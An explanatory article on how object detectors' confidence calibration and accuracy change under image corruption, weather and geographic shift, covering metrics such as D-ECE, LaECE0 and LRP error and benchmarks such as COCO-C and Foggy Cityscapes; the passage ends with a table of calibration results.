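# Object detector miscalibration under weather, image corruption and geographic shift

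## What does it mean for an object detector to be miscalibrated?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds objects in an image. It draws a rectangular box around each object and gives the box a class label, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its boxes are correct, so that about nine in ten of the boxes with a score near 0.9 mark a real object of the right class. It is miscalibrated if its scores are higher or lower than the fraction of boxes that are correct.

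Most of what engineers know about a detector comes from images that resemble its training images. On the road, it also has to handle fog, darkness, a dirty lens and cities that the training set never covered, and its accuracy usually drops. Its confidence scores may not drop with it, and for a long time few people measured whether they did. In *Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift* (2022), Munir, Khan and colleagues observed that most work on calibration had studied image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and had tested them on images from the same source as the training images.

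### Boxes, matches, precision and recall

A box consists of four numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its width and its height. A predicted box almost never exactly matches the one a human annotator drew around the same object, so an evaluator needs a rule for what is close enough. The usual rule sets a minimum intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box of the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5, the most common cut-off.

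*One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard way to match predicted boxes to real objects. A predicted box is correct (a true positive) if it has the same class as a real object and their IoU passes the cut-off. Each real object can match only one box. If several boxes qualify, the one with the highest confidence score is matched, and the rest count as false boxes (false positives) even though they sit on a real object. A real object without a matching box counts as missed (a false negative).

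Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the operating threshold, the confidence score below which a deployed detector discards a box. Raising the threshold usually increases precision because it removes more false boxes than correct ones, but each correct box it removes lowers recall.

Researchers compare detectors using average precision (AP), which doesn't depend on choosing a single confidence threshold. They gradually lower the threshold, plot precision against recall for each class, and average the areas under the curves. AP50 uses an IoU cut-off of 0.5. The standard metric for COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes, averages the APs at ten IoU cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95.

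AP depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves the precision-recall curve unchanged, so a detector can have an excellent AP even if its scores are useless as probabilities. AP doesn't help in choosing an operating threshold either. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* that AP is highest when the threshold is zero and the detector keeps every box.

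### Detection expected calibration error

For a classifier, calibration means that confidence agrees with accuracy, the share of pictures with the right label. To work out the same figure for a detector, one would have to count the candidate regions that it rightly rejected, and an outside user does not see those. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, therefore put precision in the place of accuracy. The result is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE):

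$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{prec}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

The evaluator sorts all N boxes from the test images by confidence score into M bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Bin m contains n_m boxes, prec_m is the share of them that are correct, and conf_m is their average score. The bin's calibration error is the absolute difference between prec_m and conf_m. Weighting each bin's error by n_m/N makes bins with more boxes count more.

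*Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) explains that the bins hold boxes rather than images because a detector can produce hundreds of boxes for a single image. Küppers and colleagues also defined versions that sort the boxes by position and size as well as score, and found larger errors near the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the pavement first appears. Most later studies sort by score alone.

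Suppose that a set of clear-weather images contains 100 objects and that the detector returns 100 boxes, which fall into two bins.

| Bin | Boxes | Average confidence | Correct boxes | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 60 | 0.9 | 54 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Low scores | 40 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

D-ECE is (60/100 × 0) + (40/100 × 0.1) = 0.04, which many papers would multiply by 100 and report as 4. The 70 correct boxes give a recall of 70%, and precision is also 70% because there are as many boxes as objects. An operating threshold of 0.7, between the two groups' scores, would keep only the 60 high-scoring boxes, raising precision to 90% and lowering recall to 54%.

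The D-ECE calculation does not include the 30 missed objects. If the same images had contained 200 objects and the detector had returned the same 100 boxes with the same 70 matches, recall would be 35% and D-ECE would still be 0.04. Küppers and colleagues acknowledged this limit. A missed object has no box, so it has no score to compare with recall. Detectors also do not supply the probability that a region without a box is empty, which *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tries to estimate. A low D-ECE therefore describes only the boxes the detector returned. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes that better-calibrated scores do not by themselves guarantee any particular miss rate.

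A low D-ECE does not show that the scores are informative, either. If the detector had given all 100 boxes a score of 0.7, D-ECE would be zero, but the scores would not distinguish good boxes from bad ones. This is one reason to report an accuracy measure alongside calibration results.

Calibration varies widely between detectors even in good conditions. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and tested them on held-out clear images from the same source. This is called an in-domain test because the training and test data share a source. They call their measure ECE, but it uses the formula above, with an IoU cut-off of 0.5. It was 0.016 for YOLOv8n, a small, fast detector, and 0.438 for DETR, a transformer-based detector.

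### Overconfidence and underconfidence

A detector is overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its precision, as in the example's low-scoring bin, where average confidence was 0.5 and precision was 0.4. If 24 of the 40 boxes in that bin had been correct instead of 16, precision would have been 0.6 and the detector would have been underconfident there. D-ECE would be 0.04 in both cases because the formula uses the absolute value of the gap. The signed gap shows the direction, as does a reliability diagram, which plots precision against confidence for each bin. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and bars above it indicate underconfidence.

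Halving all the scores in the example lowers the two groups' average scores to 0.45 and 0.25, while their precision stays at 0.9 and 0.4. AP does not change, but D-ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.33, all of it from underconfidence. A car with a fixed operating threshold of 0.5 could now discard most of the correct boxes. Overconfidence usually gets more attention because a confident false box may trigger a needless manoeuvre, but underconfidence can be worse when the main danger is missing pedestrians.

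### Two further measures: LaECE0 and LRP error

D-ECE depends on the IoU cut-off. Küppers and colleagues tested a pretrained Faster R-CNN detector on COCO validation images and found a D-ECE of 0.192 with a cut-off of 0.6 and 0.325 with a cut-off of 0.75. The boxes and scores were the same in both cases, but fewer boxes counted as correct under the stricter cut-off, so the scores were more overconfident.

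Localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE0) avoids the cut-off. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, introduced its forerunner, LaECE, which compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. Kuzucu and colleagues then set the cut-off to zero, so that confidence has to agree with the average IoU of all the boxes in a bin:

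$$\text{LaECE}_0 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{n_j^c}{N^c}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}_j^c - \overline{\text{IoU}}{}_j^c\,\bigr|$$

Here c runs over the K classes and j over J = 25 bins, and a box without a match has an IoU of 0. Averaging over classes gives a rare class such as "bus" the same weight as a common one such as "car". If the correct boxes in the clear-weather example have an IoU of 0.8 and the false ones overlap no object, the average IoU is 0.72 in the high bin and 0.32 in the low bin. The gap between confidence and average IoU is 0.18 in both bins, so LaECE0 is also 0.18. The detector looked nearly perfect by D-ECE but is clearly overconfident by this measure. D-ECE compares confidence with precision, while LaECE0 also accounts for how well the boxes fit, so scores on the two measures are not comparable.

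The localisation-recall-precision error (LRP error) measures accuracy, not calibration, and lower is better. Oksuz and colleagues (2020) define it at a fixed operating threshold:

$$\text{LRP} = \frac{N_{FP} + N_{FN} + \sum_{i=1}^{N_{TP}} E_i}{N_{FP} + N_{FN} + N_{TP}}, \qquad E_i = \frac{1-\text{IoU}_i}{1-\tau}$$

Each false box (FP) or missed object (FN) adds 1 to the numerator. A correct box (TP) adds only its position error E_i, which is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for a box that barely passes the cut-off τ. With 70 correct boxes at an IoU of 0.8, 30 false boxes and 30 missed objects, LRP error is 0.68 for τ = 0.5 and 0.57 for τ = 0. Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) report that Deformable DETR, a faster-training descendant of DETR, has an LRP error of 66.3 on COCO test images at τ = 0.5 and 57.3 at τ = 0. A reader therefore has to check τ before comparing LRP errors from two papers.

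LRP error can also be split into parts that are easy to interpret. Kuzucu and colleagues used these parts to describe how Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors available in 2024, performed on COCO test images. At its operating thresholds, Co-DETR found 77.3% of the objects, 89.9% of its boxes were correct, and the correct boxes had an average IoU of 81.2%.

Another of their detectors, UP-DETR, shows that calibration can improve greatly with almost no change in accuracy. It was heavily overconfident on COCO, with a LaECE0 of 34.4. They then fitted a post-hoc calibrator, a function that maps raw confidence scores to corrected ones after training. LaECE0 fell to 8.2, while LRP error barely moved, from 55.8 to 55.9.

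### Dataset shift

That repair worked on test images from the same source as the images Kuzucu and colleagues used to fit the calibrator. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The experiments on detectors cover three forms of it. The first is image corruption, such as noise or blur, which researchers usually add with software. The second is a change in weather or light, such as fog, rain, snow or darkness. The third is a move to another place or dataset, with different streets, cameras and annotators.

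Real shifts usually involve several changes at once. In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detection across domains, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) distinguish changes in how images look, how common each class is, how large objects are and how they are arranged, and how annotators draw boxes. Adding fog with software changes only how the images look, while testing on night images from another dataset can change all of these. In the study by Mahin and colleagues, the clear training images contain about two people for every truck, while the night images, which come from a different dataset, contain 829 people and 22 trucks. Changes in annotation are the easiest to overlook. If the new annotators draw tighter boxes, the IoU of an unchanged prediction can fall below 0.5, which lowers precision at every score even though the detector still detects the object as well as before.

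### Why the scores matter in driving

A car has to decide which boxes to act on. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, note that a false alarm may cause an unnecessary slowdown, while a missed pedestrian may cause a collision. Let λ be the number of false alarms that a designer will accept to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability p of being correct, keeping it produces 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it produces p missed objects, each as bad as λ false alarms. The car should therefore keep the box when p is at least 1/(1 + λ).

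The rule assumes that p is a real probability, but miscalibration harms the decision only when it moves boxes across the threshold. If a designer accepts five false alarms to save four objects, λ is 1.25 and the threshold is 0.44. If the 40 low-scoring boxes in the clear-weather example each have a score of 0.5, the rule keeps them all. It should drop them, because their true precision is 0.4. Keeping them adds 24 false alarms, while dropping them would miss 16 objects, which is equivalent to 20 false alarms. With λ = 4, the threshold is 0.2 and the same overconfidence does no harm, because the true precision is also above the threshold.

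Other software also uses the detector's output. Software that combines the camera with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) has to weigh the sensors against each other when they disagree. If it treats scores as probabilities, it gives an overconfident camera detector too much weight. Tracking software, which links boxes from one frame to the next, can use the scores too, and *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) examines how recalibrated scores affect tracking.

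Finally, a driving system can respond to low confidence by slowing down, handing control to the driver or rejecting the image altogether, as the self-aware detectors proposed by Oksuz, Joy and Dokania do. This safeguard works only if the scores fall when the boxes get worse. Mahin and colleagues warn that overconfident predictions in bad weather can raise the risk even where accuracy is still acceptable. The safeguard also doesn't cover objects that the detector misses, because they have no score, and Taylor and colleagues observe that a miss produces no signal while the car is driving.

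## How are the shifted test sets made, and how far does accuracy fall on them?

To test whether a detector's scores fall when its boxes get worse, researchers need labelled images that are harder than the training images. They either alter existing images with software, which keeps the scene and the labels the same, or collect and label photographs taken in worse weather or another place.

### COCO-C and Cityscapes-C

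The best-known shifted test sets come from the paper *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019). Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues took 15 corruptions that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had designed for testing image classifiers, and rewrote the code to work on images of any size.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
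| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of these corruptions are simple operations, and none of them simulates rain or darkness. Shot noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, the elastic transform stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture, and frost overlays pieces cut from photographs of real frost.

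Each corruption has five severity levels, so every original image yields 75 altered copies. COCO-C contains 375,000 images made from the 5,000 validation images of COCO. Cityscapes-C contains 37,500 images made from the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 cities, most of them German. A third set, PASCAL-C, uses PASCAL VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs.

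Michaelis and colleagues reserve the 15 corruptions for testing because they want to measure how a detector copes with distortions it wasn't trained on. They cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on several distortions still did badly on new ones, so a detector trained on the test corruptions could score well without being better prepared for others. For tuning a model before the test, they supply four other corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

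Two numbers summarise the results. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average accuracy over all the altered copies:

$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}$$

Here P_{c,s} is the accuracy on images with corruption c at severity s. For COCO and Cityscapes, P is the standard COCO version of AP, and for PASCAL VOC it is AP50. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of clean accuracy that survives:

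$$\text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

mPC weights all 75 combinations equally, so severe frosted-glass blur counts as much as light fog. It is a stress score and doesn't estimate a detector's average accuracy in a car on the road.

rPC can mislead if it appears alone. Michaelis and colleagues trained one detector on COCO images that they had repainted in the styles of random paintings, to make it rely less on texture. Its rPC was 65.6%, against 50.2% for the same detector trained on normal images, which looks like a large gain in robustness. But its clean AP had dropped from 36.3 to 21.5, and its mPC had dropped too, from 18.2 to 14.1. It was worse on clean and corrupted images alike. Training on normal and repainted images together worked much better, with a clean AP of 34.6 and an mPC of 20.4.

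### How far accuracy fell in 2019

The main detector tested was Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each one. Like most detectors, it has a backbone, a large network that turns the image into features, and a head that turns the features into boxes and scores. The table gives selected results, with AP on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Detector and backbone | Test images | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
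|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | COCO | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | COCO | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | COCO | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, ResNeXt-101 | COCO | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

Faster R-CNN lost half of its AP on COCO and two thirds on Cityscapes, although its initial AP was almost the same on both. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels, so a little blur or noise can remove most of the evidence that someone is there.

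A larger backbone helped on corrupted images about as much as on clean ones. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-101 in Faster R-CNN raised clean AP by 5.0 points and mPC by 5.2. Cascade R-CNN, which has a better head that refines its boxes in several steps, gained 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that once a corruption has damaged the backbone's features, a better head cannot recover what is missing. Hybrid Task Cascade did best, but it had a stronger backbone, a better head and extra training data, so its result doesn't show how much each one helped.

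### Why pixel change predicts the loss poorly

Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions that changed the pixels more did not tend to do more damage to accuracy on PASCAL-C. The root mean square change in pixel values correlated weakly and positively with rPC (r = 0.45), meaning that detectors tended to keep slightly more of their accuracy when the pixels changed more. A measure of structural similarity between the clean and altered images did only a little better at predicting rPC (r = 0.48).

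This happens because the corruptions affect local structure differently. Brightening adds a similar amount to every pixel, so the total change is large, but the difference between a dark coat and the wall behind it mostly remains. Impulse noise changes few pixels, but each one creates a false edge, and the early layers of a detector respond to edges.

Two studies show how large the mismatch between pixel change and lost accuracy can be. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured the pixel change on COCO images as a signal-to-noise ratio, which is lower when the change is greater. Over the five severities, their figures average 14.2 dB for brightness and 16.2 dB for Gaussian noise, so brightness alters the image more. In *GIFT* (2026), a study of detectors on Cityscapes-C, a plain Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of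 42.2 on clean images, 32.0 on brightened ones and 0.5 on those with Gaussian noise. The pixel changes and the accuracies come from different images, but the choice of images is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

The severity levels are also uneven. For frost, Becker and colleagues measured ratios of 12.4, 10.6, 9.7, 10.3 and 9.8 decibels at levels 1 to 5, so level 4 changes the image less than level 3. Level 3 of one corruption is therefore not equivalent to level 3 of another. They also point out that the elastic transform moves parts of the picture but leaves the labelled boxes where they were, so a detector can lose accuracy for drawing a box around the object's new position.

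### CorCOCO, the version in calibration papers

Many calibration papers use a set called CorCOCO (or Cor-COCO) instead of COCO-C, with the same COCO validation images and the same family of corruptions. *Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as random corruptions at random severities, and *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan, 2023) gives much the same description. CorCOCO is therefore one mixed test set with one score, while COCO-C has 75 separate scores. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania use a similar design for their self-aware detectors, assigning each image one corruption and one severity in rotation.

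AP on a mixed set differs from mPC because the evaluator ranks the boxes from all the images together, including those from a slightly pixelated image and those from one with heavy snow. Mixing can also hide calibration errors. Suppose a detector is overconfident by 0.1 on noisy images and underconfident by 0.1 on blurred ones, and each kind supplies half of the boxes in a bin. The errors cancel, and the bin adds nothing to D-ECE.

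Accuracy falls about as much as it does on COCO-C. DINO in this table is a transformer-based detector related to DETR, and FCOS is a simpler detector that predicts boxes directly from each point of the feature map.

| Detector | Measure | COCO | CorCOCO | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | AP | 44.0 | 23.9 | 54% |
| UP-DETR | AP | 37.1 | 19.9 | 54% |
| DINO | AP | 49.0 | 27.3 | 56% |
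| FCOS | AP50 | 54.9 | 30.0 | 55% |

The first three rows come from Munir and colleagues and the last from Pathiraja and colleagues. Both papers may well have used the same images for the random test set, since they share an author and an institution, and their AP50 figures for Deformable DETR almost agree, at 35.8 and 35.5.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary detectors still lose about half of their accuracy. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method for robustness and also reports results for detectors trained without it. A plain Faster R-CNN fell from 37.6 to 17.5 on COCO-C, slightly worse than the 2019 result. YOLOv8s, a small one-stage detector released in 2023, fell from 46.1 to 25.5, keeping 55% of its accuracy.

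*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested newer models on COCO images with mixed corruptions. YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR also lost accuracy steadily as severity rose. Adapting a detector to the corrupted images during the test does not fully restore its accuracy. In *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025), Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, averaged 24.1 AP on COCO-C with one such method. It scored 45.3 in fog but only 7.6 under zoom blur.

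The largest comparison, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), scores each of 61 detectors by its lowest AP under any corruption at a given severity. This worst-case AP correlates strongly with clean accuracy, and detectors with transformer backbones are slightly more robust than most others. But at severity 3, worst-case AP is very low for every detector. Most corruptions leave AP at a reasonable level, and the very low scores come from a few that use the geometry of the scene, including fog and two kinds of motion blur.

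The clearest progress comes from replacing the backbone. *GIFT* compares a plain Faster R-CNN with one that uses DINOv2, a large vision model that Meta trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, as its backbone. DINOv2 is not a version of the DINO detector. The DINOv2 backbone is frozen, so training on Cityscapes changes only the detector's head. The scores below are AP50 on Cityscapes-C, averaged over the corruptions in each group.

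| Images | Plain Faster R-CNN | With frozen DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.2 | 44.0 |
| Noise | 0.9 | 14.8 |
| Blur | 13.5 | 27.0 |
| Weather | 19.1 | 34.7 |
| Digital | 24.5 | 37.2 |
| All 15 corruptions (mPC) | 15.4 | 29.3 |

The two detectors are nearly equal on clean images, but the DINOv2 version keeps 67% of its accuracy under corruption, while the plain one keeps 36%. With DINOv2, AP50 on snow rises from 2.2 to 25.2. Some of the gain may come from DINOv2 being much larger than the backbone it replaces. Its training images may also have included plenty of snow, blur and grain, which would make the corruptions less new to it than the benchmark's rule is meant to ensure.

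Careful fine-tuning raises accuracy further. The method in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) gained 6.3 points of mPC over a Faster R-CNN with DINOv2. *GIFT* adjusts the backbone while largely preserving the angles between its learned weights. This gave an mPC of 43.5, which is higher than the plain Faster R-CNN's score on clean images. These figures use AP50, so they cannot be compared with the 2019 mPC of 12.2, which also averages over stricter cut-offs. *GIFT* evaluates accuracy but not calibration.

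### Foggy Cityscapes

The fog in COCO-C does not vary with distance. The software adds a similar haze to a car ten metres away and a building at the end of the street, whereas in real fog nearby objects stay fairly clear and distant ones fade.

Foggy Cityscapes, which Christos Sakaridis, Dengxin Dai and Luc Van Gool published in 2018, reproduces this effect. The Cityscapes cameras recorded stereo pairs, and the small shift of each point between the left and right images gives its distance. From these shifts the researchers built a depth map, which holds the distance d(x) in metres for every pixel x. The next step is to compute the transmission, the fraction of light from the object that reaches the camera without being scattered:

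$$t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

The attenuation coefficient β sets how thick the fog is. Finally, the software blends the clear image R with the airlight L, the grey-white glow of the fog itself, which is the same for the whole picture:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + L\,\bigl(1 - t(x)\bigr)$$

Fog multiplies the difference in brightness between two surfaces at the same distance, such as a pedestrian's coat and the wall just behind it, by t, because the airlight term is the same for both and cancels out. With β = 0.02 per metre, t is e⁻¹ = 0.37 at 50 m and e⁻² = 0.14 at 100 m. If the coat has a brightness of 0.2, the wall 0.6 and the airlight 0.9, the foggy image shows the coat and wall at 0.64 and 0.79 at 50 m, and at 0.81 and 0.86 at 100 m. The difference between them falls from 0.40 without fog to 0.15 at 50 m and 0.05 at 100 m.

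The dataset has three fog levels, and the table shows how much contrast survives at each.

| β (per metre) | At 50 m | At 100 m | At 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 78% | 61% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 0.02 | 37% | 14% | 5% |

Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. By that definition, visibility at the three levels is about 600, 300 and 150 m.

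Foggy Cityscapes uses the labels from the clear images, so a pedestrian at 150 m still counts as an object even when only 5% of the contrast is left. A person labelling a photograph of real fog might miss that pedestrian, so part of the fall in recall comes from objects that a real fog dataset might leave out.

Calibration papers usually test on the thickest fog. Munir and colleagues trained Deformable DETR on clear Cityscapes images, and its AP fell from 26.8 on clear images to 17.3 on the 500 validation images with severe fog. It kept 65% of its AP, while Michaelis and colleagues' Faster R-CNN kept about half at the same fog density (β). Such numbers are safest to compare within one paper. For Deformable DETR on clear Cityscapes, Munir and colleagues report an AP50 of 49.5 and Pathiraja and colleagues report 71.0, a gap so large that they may have counted different classes.

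### Real photographs

The next table lists the main real datasets used in experiments on detector calibration and uncertainty. Whether a dataset is shifted depends on the detector's training data. For example, BDD100K is a shifted test set for a detector trained on Cityscapes but an in-domain one for a detector trained on BDD100K.

| Test set | Size | Place | Conditions | What differs from the training data |
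|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 4,006 images | Switzerland | Fog, night, rain and snow, about 1,000 images each | From Cityscapes: weather or light, roads, camera |
| BDD100K, weather and time tags | 725 images per weather type in Michaelis and colleagues' version | United States | Clear, rainy, snowy; day, night | From clear daytime BDD100K: mainly weather or light |
| BDD100K, daylight only | About 5,200 images in Munir and colleagues' version | United States | Day | From Cityscapes: country, cameras, annotators |
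| DAWN | 1,000 images | Many places, collected from the web | Fog, rain, snow, sandstorms | From any driving dataset: nearly everything |
| KITTI | 7,481 labelled images | Karlsruhe, Germany | Day, mostly dry | From Cityscapes: camera, image shape, city |
| nuImages | About 93,000 labelled images | Boston and Singapore | Day and night, dry and rainy | From BDD100K: cities, cameras, annotators |
| Objects365 subset | 45,000 images in Oksuz, Joy and Dokania's version | Photographs from the web | Everyday scenes | From COCO: photographs, annotators, class definitions |
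| OpenImages subset | Varies by study; the full set has about 1.9 million images with boxes | Photographs from the web | Everyday scenes | From COCO: photographs, labelling method, class definitions |

Some of these sets also serve as training data. Pathiraja and colleagues train on KITTI and test on Cityscapes, and Oksuz, Joy and Dokania train on nuImages and test on BDD100K.

ACDC comes closest to isolating the effect of weather because it pairs each image with another of roughly the same scene in normal conditions. A researcher can, for example, compare a snowy street with the same street on a clear day. The dataset was designed for segmentation, which labels every pixel, so the boxes used to test detectors are derived from the objects' outlines.

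The BDD100K weather tags are convenient but coarse. Michaelis and colleagues found that many "rainy" images show only a wet road, and the validation set contains 13 foggy images, too few for a meaningful test. They also made their clear, rainy and snowy sets the same size, because AP tends to fall as a test set grows. A study that compares 5,000 clear images with 700 rainy ones could therefore understate the effect of rain.

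Accuracy can fall further on another dataset than in bad weather. The Deformable DETR that Munir and colleagues trained on Cityscapes had an AP of 26.8 on Cityscapes, 17.3 in severe simulated fog and 10.2 on the BDD100K daylight images. These American images had no fog, but they differed from Cityscapes in their cameras, streets, vehicles and annotators. The AP alone does not show how much each difference contributed to the drop.

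### Sim10k, a rendered source

Sim10k consists of 10,000 street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with labels for cars. These experiments mostly use it for training. The game engine already has the position of every car, so it can supply the boxes without human annotators. Researchers typically train on 8,000 of the images, use 1,000 for the in-domain test, and test the detector on real cars in Cityscapes or BDD100K.

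In Munir and colleagues' version of this experiment, Deformable DETR was trained on game images from Sim10k and had an AP for cars of 65.9 on Sim10k and 23.5 on BDD100K's American roads. It kept 36% of its accuracy, close to the 38% that the detector trained on real European streets in Cityscapes kept on the same daylight images across all its classes. The Sim10k detector had an easier task because it only had to find cars.

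## What happens to confidence on corrupted COCO and Cityscapes images?

Corruption roughly halves an ordinary detector's accuracy. Earlier experiments on image classifiers gave researchers reason to expect that the detector's confidence would not fall as much.

### The expectation from image classification

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes. They tested each network on 80 altered versions of its test images, made by applying 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. COCO-C uses corruptions from the same family. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the counterpart of D-ECE for classifiers.

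Both accuracy and calibration worsened as severity rose. The table shows the spread of ECE over the altered versions. On a quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions, for example, the uncorrected network had an ECE of at least 0.288.

| Test images | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uncorrected network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
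| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Uncorrected network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling, the simplest post-hoc calibrator, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen on clean held-out images, before turning them into probabilities. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points. Ovadia and colleagues also found that networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come from size alone.

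In this study, temperature scaling lowered the median ECE on CIFAR-10 by 61% and the upper quartile by 38%, so it helped less on the harder images but still helped. It did real harm only on a dataset of online advertisements, where the researchers simulated shift by replacing some of the input values at random and the median ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.113. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) cites the study for the view that most post-hoc methods work only on in-domain images, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

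### How Kuzucu and colleagues tested detectors

The closest equivalent for detectors is the 2024 study by Kuzucu and colleagues. They split the COCO validation images into halves of 2,500 and the Cityscapes validation images into halves of 250. They chose the operating thresholds on one half of each dataset and tested on clean and corrupted copies of the other.

Each class uses the operating threshold that gives the lowest LRP error on the clean images. LaECE0 and LRP error both include every box that scores above its class's threshold.

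Their corrupted images are milder than those of Michaelis and colleagues. They used only severities 1 to 3, because stronger corruption can make small objects disappear, and they replaced frosted-glass and zoom blur with speckle noise and Gaussian blur. They computed each measure separately for the 45 combinations of 15 corruptions and three severities, then averaged the results.

For COCO, they used a Deformable DETR model that others had trained and released. For Cityscapes, they trained their own for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of the usual 50, because Cityscapes has about one-fortieth as many training images as COCO. Longer training on larger images cut the D-ECE on clean Cityscapes images from 13.8 to 2.9.

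### Calibration error rose a little and accuracy fell a lot

The table gives their results, on a scale of 0 to 100, for models without any calibration method. LVIS uses COCO's photographs but labels more than 1,000 classes, many of them rare. Seesaw is a training loss designed for rare classes. The last three models outline objects instead of drawing boxes, so their IoU compares outlines.

| Model | Dataset | LaECE0, clean | LaECE0, corrupted | LRP error, clean | LRP error, corrupted |
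|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | COCO | 12.7 | 14.6 | 57.3 | 71.5 |
| Deformable DETR | Cityscapes | 20.3 | 21.4 | 57.2 | 80.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | LVIS | 25.2 | 25.9 | 74.7 | 83.8 |
| Mask R-CNN with Seesaw | LVIS | 25.0 | 26.3 | 73.1 | 83.3 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN with Seesaw | LVIS | 26.4 | 27.9 | 70.7 | 82.0 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | COCO, outlines | 26.2 | 26.8 | 60.5 | 73.9 |
| QueryInst | COCO, outlines | 11.5 | 13.0 | 56.4 | 69.9 |
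| Mask2Former | COCO, outlines | 31.3 | 32.8 | 54.1 | 67.8 |

Corruption raised LaECE0 in all eight rows, by at most 1.9 points, while LRP error rose by 9 to 23 points. In the Cityscapes row where accuracy fell most, LaECE0 rose by only 1.1 points. Missed objects raise LRP error but are not counted in LaECE0.

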